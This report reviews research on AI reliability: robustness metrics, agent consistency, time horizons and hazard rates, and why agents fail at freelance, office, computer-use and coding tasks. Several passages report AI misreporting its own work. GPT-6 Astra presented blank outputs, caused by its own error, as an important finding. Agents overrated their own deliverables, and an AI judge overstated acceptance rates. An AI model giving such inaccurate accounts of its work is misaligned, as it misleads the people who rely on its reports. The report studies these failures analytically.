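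A generally better classifier will usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from ordinary accuracy. They fitted a trend that predicts accuracy on new photographs from accuracy on the standard test, and defined a classifier's "effective robustness" as the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy on the new photographs. If the trend predicts 70% for a classifier and it scores 72%, its effective robustness is two percentage points. Partial correlation uses residuals in the same way.

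Effective robustness to common distortions such as blur had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For alterations designed to fool classifiers, the correlation was −0.05. Someone who already knew a classifier's ordinary accuracy would have learned little from these tests about how it would handle the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

Ordinary accuracy, by contrast, often predicted accuracy on new data very well. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. In one test, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 had to classify images from 2016 to 2018. Ordinary accuracy accounted for 98% of the variance in accuracy on the later images, after a standard rescaling of both scores.

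The two findings are consistent, since artificial distortions added little partly because ordinary accuracy already predicted so much. If easy tests resemble the distortions and general capability resembles ordinary accuracy, this precedent suggests using a general index first and expecting the easy test to add little. The analogy is loose, however, because every classifier had the same task before and after the photographs changed, while a language model that answers a trick question and then repairs software is doing two different tasks. General capability may therefore leave more unexplained for language models.

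Accuracy on the standard test predicted how the classifiers would rank on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. But nearly all of them were less accurate on the new photographs, although people do about equally well on both sets.

#### Photographs chosen because a model failed

One of the natural test sets, ImageNet-A, resembles Humanity's First Exam in how its makers chose the questions. They collected photographs from the web and kept only those that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set. Above that level, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

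A test built this way exaggerates the difference between models just above the selecting model and those below it. It can also become outdated quickly. When SWAG, a commonsense test built with a similar filter, was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

A theory by Miller and colleagues may help explain why such tests behave differently. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that accuracy on new data closely follows accuracy on the original data if the change in the data is unrelated to the particular models. The relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. Writers who keep the questions that models fail somewhat resemble such an adversary, because they choose questions with particular models' weaknesses in mind.

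### When the average hides a reversal

Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions, in which ordinary accuracy did not predict accuracy on data from a new source. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy on images of breast tissue scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently.

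Later studies found cases where the relationship reversed. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated* (2022) reports that better accuracy on data like the training data (in-distribution, or ID) went with worse accuracy on data unlike it (out-of-distribution, or OOD) for the same tissue images and for four of five other datasets. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a curved relationship when models rely on misleading cues, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation turned negative when such cues were combined with many wrong labels in the training data.

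A strong positive correlation overall can also hide a negative one in most of the data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,800 models that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. Across all 71,433 X-rays from a new source, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. But on 55,000 of those X-rays, or 77%, it was −0.60. The overall correlation was still positive because the models' results on the remaining images varied enough to outweigh the negative correlation.

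The researchers used an algorithm to search for a group of images with a negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising than if they had chosen the group in advance. But they checked the result on models not used in the search, and randomly chosen groups of images still showed the positive correlation. The size of the group with the negative correlation also varied greatly. In a set of sketches of everyday objects, it was only about 6% of the images.

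These studies qualify the advice to rely on general capability. A general index could predict an office's average error rate well even if stronger models did worse on one kind of job. An easy test aimed at that job might then add information that the index lacks. Researchers would need records of which tasks each model got wrong to find such a job, because an average score can't show where stronger models do worse.

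## Are working agents unreliable in the same way as models answering easy questions?

Agents fail in some of the same ways as models answering easy questions. Their failures cluster in particular tasks, and rewording a request can turn a success into a failure. But no study has shown that the models least reliable on easy questions also make the least reliable agents. Agents can fix some mistakes before they finish, which a model giving a single reply has less chance to do.

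### Fifteen models on two kinds of job

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. In GAIA, the agent browses the web, runs code or reads files to find a short factual answer. People typically get more than 90% of these questions right, so GAIA is close to a human-easy test in which most answers take several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent works in customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds for a simulated customer. The study used all 165 tasks in one part of GAIA but only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

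Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then gave it five rewordings of each instruction, simulated faults in its tools, and changed the format of its data, for example by writing dates differently. They also asked the agent how confident it was in its work. From fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they took four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | What it covers | Main result |
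|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Outcomes varied in all the models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, new data formats and rewording | High for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better average confidence, but little progress on GAIA in spotting which answers are wrong |
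| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | Fewer violations in the newest models |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

#### Measuring consistency

For each task, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

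(2*p* − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes give 0.36 (0.6²), and three give 0.04 (0.2²). Two agents with the same 60% accuracy can therefore have very different outcome consistency. An agent that solves the same 60 out of 100 tasks in every run scores 1, while one that solves each task in three of five runs scores 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one partly depends on it. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every run of every task would score about 0.23 on average over five runs, while one with a 90% chance would score about 0.71, even though both agents' errors are purely random. An agent that fails every time also scores well. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger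 models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

#### Small gains in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. This is partly because robustness to faults and to new formats makes up two ninths of the reliability score, and most models were already near the maximum on both. Outcome consistency had much more room to improve but remained low.

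The researchers removed one source of variation by making models choose the most probable next word wherever the settings allowed it. From run to run, the agents chose similar types of action but in different orders. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the number of other requests on the server. Agents in ordinary use could be even less consistent, because their models usually pick words partly at random.

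Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Agents coped well with tool faults, such as timeouts and error messages, but several did much worse when the researchers reworded their instructions.

The fault test may have been too mild to support much of a contrast. It triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the published code, the testing program then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. About a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would remain after all three retries, so the agent would have to deal with an error on only about 2% of its calls.

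Rewording mattered much more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request leads to the same few actions however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search and base every later step on the results. Some rewordings may also have changed the question. In one published example, a request for the most recent census data available became one for "recent census data".

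Newer models, especially Claude models, gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, although nearly all agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at giving lower confidence to their wrong answers. A user might therefore know roughly how often an agent fails but get no warning about a particular answer. The newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, as judged by a language model. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

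### Would more capable agents be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so its reliability would not need to be measured separately. But they argue that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until agents are always right, it matters whether an agent fails the same tasks every time, because users can then avoid those tasks and developers can investigate them.

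The reply justifies measuring reliability, but it doesn't show that reliability is unrelated to capability. Reliability rose with accuracy on τ-bench, and models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. The study used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, which is too few to establish how closely reliability usually tracks capability.

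The study also provides weak evidence that reliability on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. GAIA has three levels of difficulty, with questions that take from one or two steps to six or more. Models that coped well with faults and new formats on the easy questions tended to do so on the hard ones. But most models did well on both measures, so there was little difference between them to predict, and robustness to rewording was less stable across the levels.

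### Is a model that is brittle at arithmetic also brittle with tools?

If easy tests reveal general brittleness, a model whose arithmetic depends on the wording of the question should also be sensitive to wording when it uses tools. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, came close to testing this. They gave each model many equivalent wordings of the same question and measured the share it answered correctly, which they call the question's accessibility. A question is brittle for a model that answers only some of its wordings correctly.

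The two most relevant of their six benchmarks are GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right software function with the right inputs. Making such a call is one step of an agent's work. The table shows the median across models.

| | School arithmetic (21 models) | Tool calling (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original wording | 93.8% | 74.2% |
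| Correct in every wording | 77.8% | 58.2% |
| Brittle | 19.7% | 23.5% |

A typical model looked almost perfect at school arithmetic, but on about a fifth of the problems, whether it succeeded depended on the wording. That share is not quite comparable with the one for tool calling, because the tool-calling questions typically had ten wordings and the arithmetic problems seven, and each extra wording is another chance for the result to change.

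Models can also change their answers when asked the same question again, so the researchers compared rewording a question with repeating it, for four models on arithmetic and two sets of factual questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, rewording changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating did. They didn't make this comparison for tool calling. Unlike Rabanser and colleagues, they used separate language models to check that each rewording kept the original meaning, and human reviewers agreed with the checks on 97.7% of the arithmetic pairs they reviewed.

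The direct test would be to rank the 18 models by their brittle shares on arithmetic and on tool calling and compare the two orders. Faghih and colleagues don't report that correlation, although they have published the models' answers, so someone else could calculate it. Their averages before and after changes to a model allow an indirect check:

| Change | Brittle share, arithmetic | Brittle share, tool calling |
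|---|---|---|
| Moving to the next larger model in a family | 28.0% → 16.8% | 30.1% → 23.5% |
| Turning on extended thinking in six Qwen3 models | 25.9% → 19.1% | 29.5% → 32.3% |

Larger models were less brittle at both arithmetic and tool calling, which general capability could explain. Extended thinking made the Qwen3 models less brittle at arithmetic but slightly more brittle at tool calling. It raised their tool-calling accuracy, but many of the extra successes depended on the wording. Someone who had measured only arithmetic would have expected tool calling to become less brittle too.

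These results are averages for small or older models, and a single function call is much simpler than a whole job. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that brittleness is one fixed trait that any easy test can reveal.

Different changes to the same problems can make different models fail. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school arithmetic problems in seven ways, with up to five levels of severity, and recorded when each of four models fell below 80% of its normal accuracy. GPT-4o mini broke down when the problems included unnecessary material, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled this well. The stronger models coped with rewording, but all four broke down when given added instructions that conflicted with the task. Testing only rewording would have missed that weakness, which could matter a great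 deal for an agent that reads web pages and emails written by strangers.

### How small errors add up

Even a rare mistake could ruin a long job. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the steps are independent and a single error spoils the result.

The calculation changes if the agent catches and repairs some of its errors. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors that it repairs, and *n* the number of steps. The chance of success is:

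[1 − *e*(1 − *r*)]^*n*

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can handle tasks about ten times as long as an agent that repairs none, with the same chance of success. An agent can therefore fail a modest share of easy questions and still do well on long tasks, but only if it detects its mistakes.

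Some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. A program that crashes produces an error message, but nothing alerts an agent that has miscounted the boxes in a photograph or recalled the usual notice rule instead of the one in the contract. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps. Half of these errors produce a signal, and it repairs nine in ten of those, but the other half are silent and it repairs none. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 58%, compared with 90% if it repaired nine in ten of all its errors. Most of the errors left unrepaired are silent, as are many failures on easy questions.

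A second agent that checks the first one's work may miss the same errors if both are built on the same model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which such agents tended to fail together. If each agent misses 10% of errors, we can't assume that only 1% (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both. In the worst case, the second agent misses every error that the first one missed, so the check catches none of them.

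Error rates also probably vary between tasks. An agent with an average error rate of 1% per step might make no errors in half of its tasks and have a 2% error rate in the rest. It would then complete 57% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the rate were 1% in every task.

Multiplying average per-step reliability across a task can therefore be badly misleading. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives about 2%. The projected success rate also falls much more slowly with task length than it would under a constant error rate, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the risk of failure accelerates as a task goes on.

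### How success falls with task length

METR has the most detailed data on this question. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in METR's original study, the leading models of early 2025 succeeded on nearly all tasks that took people less than about four minutes and on fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. Horizons have grown so quickly since then that METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

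*Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that METR attributes this growth mainly to better reliability and error recovery. That fits the arithmetic above, because an agent that corrects more of its errors can complete longer tasks even if it makes errors just as often.

#### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simple rule fits METR's results fairly well. The rule is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Under this rule, the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a horizon of one hour would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

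Under the same rule, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weak because, in the formula for repairs, an agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors still has a constant, though lower, hazard rate. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show whether an agent makes few errors or makes many and repairs most of them.

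In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*]

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *λ* sets how quickly success declines. The hazard rate stays constant during the task if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. This would mean that the further an agent gets into a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

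The choice of curve greatly affects predictions of near-perfect reliability. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about six seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, which would be around two minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't give a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Most easy questions also take a person seconds or a few minutes, so these curves are least certain at the task lengths where they could be compared with easy tests.

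#### Hard tasks or tired agents?

The hazard rate may only appear to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half, and the hazard rate stays constant within each task. Across all the tasks, 29% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 9% of those that survive eight hours fail in the ninth, because nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

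Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a horizon curve alone can't show whether an agent's hazard rate is constant, falling or rising during a task, because all three can produce the same curve. Repeated runs can help distinguish them. With a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on an equally demanding two-hour task. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding twice should therefore be half its ordinary 50% horizon. It should be less than half if the hazard rate falls during a task and more than half if it rises.

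In METR's data, Zhao's median estimates for the leading models imply that the length for two successes was about 70% to 76% of the ordinary horizon. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, including GPT-5 and o3, the results pointed to a rising rate. The newer dataset was less clear, because none of the leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

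A rising hazard rate could mean that early mistakes make later ones more likely, or that long tasks are harder for agents than the time people take suggests. Zhao points out that only experiments on the same task at several lengths could separate these explanations. A study of web agents cited in *Beyond the Leaderboard* comes fairly close to such an experiment. Success rates fell from 40% to 50% to below 10% when researchers placed the same task in a longer history of interactions, even though the agent still had the information it needed. A long history can evidently cause failures that a test with one short question would not reveal.

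#### The same tasks fail again and again

METR's repeated runs also show that agents' failures cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result only 3% of the time. An analysis of METR's wider data, cited by Zhao, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result throughout, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent.

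Errors in Humanity's First Exam cluster in a similar way, but that doesn't show the causes are the same. An agent may fail a particular three-hour task every time because it lacks some specialised knowledge, which is a different problem from miscounting mugs.

The clustering does make past results more informative. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, it also succeeds on half of all attempts in this range, but after one success on a task it has about an 83% chance of succeeding on that task again. A company can therefore learn much more from testing an agent repeatedly on the company's recurring jobs than from the average score, as long as its staff don't phrase their requests very differently from the tests.

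## When AI fails at real work, is an elementary mistake the cause?

Elementary mistakes seem to spoil much of AI's work, but they are probably not the main obstacle for the best current models. In 2025, more than half of the freelance work that agents produced had a defect such as a file that wouldn't open, a missing part or two pictures that didn't match. Reports on the leading models of late 2026 mostly describe weak judgement and design. No study separated elementary mistakes from other failures, so these conclusions rest on categories that researchers created for different purposes.

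An elementary mistake caused a failure if most people could have avoided or noticed the mistake without special training, and the work would have been acceptable without it. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* quotes Sehwag, who helped create a test of freelance work. Her example is an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for. An elementary mistake caused this failure if the client had supplied the dimensions and the rest of the design was sound, but not if the window would also have leaked, because the design would still have been unacceptable with the right dimensions.

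### Freelance projects

Sehwag's test is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as a success if at least two of the three evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the professional's.

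The best agent of 2025 succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. To find out why, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons evaluators wrote in about 400 evaluations and gave each piece of work one or more labels. The last column below is an inference from their descriptions.

| Problem | Share of work affected | Typical examples | Elementary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, unusable formats | Usually |
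| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Missing parts, a video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | Easy to notice, but not always easy to avoid |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view | Easy to notice, but not always easy to avoid |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings, robotic voice-overs | Mostly not |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some work had several problems. Every piece of work had at least one label, so the 54.4% without the "poor quality" label had at least one of the other three. The share with at least one of those three can't exceed their sum, 68.1%. So between 54% and 68% of the work had a defect that a client could probably have noticed quickly.

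That doesn't mean elementary mistakes caused 54% to 68% of the failures. An agent that delivers an 8-second video instead of the requested 8-minute animation may have overlooked the length, or it may have been unable to produce anything longer. Anyone can see that the video is too short, even though few people could make the full animation. Only the agent's failure to notice or report the problem is clearly an elementary mistake.

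At most, fixing the other problems could also have made the 54.4% of work without the "poor quality" label acceptable, and the real share is probably much lower. Evaluators can't judge the design inside a file that won't open, and they spent an average of only 11 minutes on each evaluation. If the file had opened, they might have rejected the design instead.

Even so, missed checks seem to have contributed to many failures. Mazeika and colleagues say many occurred because agents couldn't check their work and fix their mistakes, especially in visual and interactive projects such as architecture and games. Some agents delivered files in unusable formats, even though their instructions listed the formats evaluators could open. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, possibly because they misread an image.

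The 2025 data therefore suggest that elementary mistakes were common in failed freelance work, but they don't show how often such a mistake was the only problem.

#### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Agents have improved greatly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The shares in the table come from agents that failed nearly every task, so they may not describe newer agents' failures.

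Some of the improvement came from better checking. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's instructions, and the first agent then corrects it. The results improved. This is better evidence about causes than a label, because the researchers changed something and saw an effect. But they also gave agents better tools and up to 24 hours per project, and they don't report how much the critic contributed.

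The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work. They would still not satisfy a client, but their faults are less elementary. In one project, the agent had to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. It produced a convincing ring, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, which a jeweller would object to but many other people might not notice.

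A failure by GPT-5.5 is harder to classify, because it involved both a 3D model that takes skill to build and a mismatch that takes very little skill to see. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. The agent delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the

picture didn't match its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

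Automated checks can miss such mismatches too. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI agent as a judge, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The agent ranked models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), but it overstated how much of their work was acceptable. The researchers think this happened because proper checking requires opening each project in professional software and inspecting it, which agents still do poorly.

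#### Longer projects did not fail more often

The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional would need for a project increased. If small slips accumulated with every step, longer projects should have failed more often. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

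This suggests that the type of work mattered more than the number of chances to make a small mistake. The evidence is limited, because success rates of 6% to 16% amount to only about 15 to 38 successful projects per model, which leaves few at each project length. A project that takes a person a long time may also need few steps from an agent. But the pattern is a reason to doubt that an accumulation of small mistakes explains most failures in freelance work.

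### Office work

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers shorter tasks, such as writing, web research and administration, from many professions. Mazeika and colleagues say models were already close to human performance on it in 2025. Elementary mistakes evidently don't prevent good results on most tasks of this kind.

However, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but not to show that AI can take over whole jobs. An employee also has to find the relevant information, and can make mistakes in doing so that a self-contained task rules out.

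Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and judged the results by the standards that apply to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. By the standards for employees, every piece of work either needed revision or was unacceptable.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts but designed one so crowded that it didn't communicate its message. A designer at Epoch made a clean, simple chart for the same task. Fable 5.1's failure was weak design rather than an elementary mistake. Epoch has removed a more basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

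Another failure is closer to getting an easy question wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Choosing the limit takes some technical knowledge, but any careful person might ask why more than a fifth of the answers were blank. The mistake resembles the car wash failures because the experiment depended on an unstated condition, that the models had enough room to answer.

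Hong and colleagues give examples of failures but don't count them by cause, so we can't tell how common elementary mistakes were. The general pattern they report looks more like poor judgement.

#### Do better models make different mistakes?

In AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, models work on projects that would take weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of tasks. The types of error change as models improve, with failures of basic execution found in the weaker models. This suggests that elementary mistakes explain a smaller share of stronger models' failures.

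Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, goes further in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), writing that the model's unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it to turn the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course into an enjoyable website. He checked the work himself and with other AI models and found no major errors. But the first version was dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also interpreted the poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them.

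Mollick is one experienced user describing projects he chose himself, so his account can't show how often simple errors occur. He also stayed involved throughout. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. Missed checks are therefore still part of the explanation, although recognising that a website is dull takes more judgement than recognising that a file is empty.

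A comparison with Humanity's First Exam supports Mollick's view. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on that exam with about 98%. Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for employees. Near-perfect results on easy questions are therefore not enough for acceptable office work. The remaining errors, about 2%, could still matter in a task with many steps, but the failures Epoch describes in the earlier models suggest that fixing these errors would leave much of the problem unsolved.

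### Using a computer

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of failures. It tested agents on simple errands, such as putting a product in a shopping cart or saving a tutorial video, using imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In one version of each errand, a written request describes exactly what the user wants. In another, the agent, while working, receives footage filmed from the user's point of view. It may have to work out which tortillas the user is cooking with, and the user may change the request along the way.

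A language model labelled each failed attempt with the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected. Human reviewers handled some unclear cases. The table combines the counts for GPT-6.1 Terra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and qwen3.5-27b.

| Mistake | Written request (82 labelled failures) | Footage during the task (260 labelled failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: acting on a visual detail that the footage contradicts | 0% | 13% |
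| Intent: guessing what an unclear request refers to, or following an outdated one | 0% | 35% |
| Linking: choosing an item that conflicts with the request | 90% | 43% |
| State control: taking an invalid action or failing to make a needed change | 9% | 8% |
| Verification: making an error at the end, such as undoing a correct result | 1% | 1% |

Linking failures, in which a model chooses an item that conflicts with a written request, look like elementary mistakes. The 90% is weaker support than it seems for the idea that such mistakes cause failures, because 67 of the 74 linking failures came from the two weakest models, Kimi K2.6 and qwen3.5-27b. For GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek, linking accounted for only 7 of 13 labelled failures. Another 48 of the four models' 130 failures with written requests had no label.

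Some of the apparent mistakes may also be faults in the test. Two reviewers checked a sample of 40 tasks, and both accepted only 90% of them. GPT-6.1 Terra failed just 6% of errands with written requests, so disputed answers could explain some of those failures.

The absence of perception failures in the first column does not show how well agents read screens. Chen and colleagues defined perception errors by comparing an agent's behaviour with the footage, and that version had no footage. The agents also received a text description of each web page, so they could select a button without finding it in the screenshot.

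#### What changed when the agent had to look

Comparing the written and footage versions of the same errands gives better evidence than the labels. Across six models, the average failure rate was 36.6% when the agent had to get the details from footage and 13.9% when it received them in writing, which is 62% lower.

Most of the difference seems to come from having to work out what the user meant from the footage and the conversation. The timing of the information wasn't the main reason, since agents that received the whole recording and all the requests before they started succeeded 64.2% of the time, almost the same as when the information arrived during the task.

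This can be consistent with the 13% of failures labelled as perception, because the labels record where an agent's behaviour visibly went wrong, which isn't always where the difficulty began. For example, an agent that can't tell which tortillas are on the table may guess and choose the wrong ones. That could count as an intent or linking failure, even though a clearer view would have prevented it.

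Other failures were more clearly elementary mistakes. When a user changed a request, agents sometimes found the right new product but left the old one in the cart. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash opened a suitable video and then stopped without saving it.

A successful errand can also hide a mistake. In one task, the user wanted the candy next to a blue bag, but the bag had a different candy on each side. GPT-6.1 Terra asked which one the user meant. Three other agents passed because they chose the right candy without asking, even though they had no information about which one was right.

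Elementary mistakes therefore cause many failures in these errands, but the errands offer few chances to fail in any other way. Putting the right tortillas in a cart doesn't require taste, specialised knowledge or a long plan. Customer-service tasks are somewhat closer to paid work. The most common rule violations in them were wrong charges and refunds, but a wrong refund could come from an elementary mistake, such as misreading a booking, or from misunderstanding a complicated policy.

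UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weakest model that Chen and colleagues tested, fits the pattern in AA-Briefcase. All 598 of its labelled failures were state-control errors, which means it couldn't carry out basic actions reliably enough for its other weaknesses to show.

### Coding

FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the company Cognition, grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainers would merge them into the main code. Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. We can't tell from the score alone whether the failed changes had elementary mistakes. A maintainer might reject a change for one, such as ignoring an instruction, but also because the code is hard to read or fits badly with the rest of the project.

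Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted (undone) did not rise.

If AI had added many elementary mistakes that nobody caught before they were merged, the share of reverted changes would probably have gone up. But this measure misses a lot, because reviewers and automated tests may have stopped many mistakes before merging, developers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, and some faults stay hidden for months. Also, if the company makes twice as many changes and the same share are bad enough to revert, it ends up with twice as many bad changes.

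The result is evidence that a company can use AI heavily without a visible increase in this kind of failure. It doesn't show whether the models made few elementary mistakes or the developers caught them, and it doesn't explain the failures that remained. So for coding, it is unproven that elementary mistakes are a major cause of failed work.

### Medicine

Researchers can alter medical exam questions just as they alter famous puzzles. To show that a lower score on the altered questions matters for patients, they would have to compare the drop with the mistakes the same models make in clinics. Clinics differ from exams because a doctor may check the model's advice and patients rarely match textbook cases.

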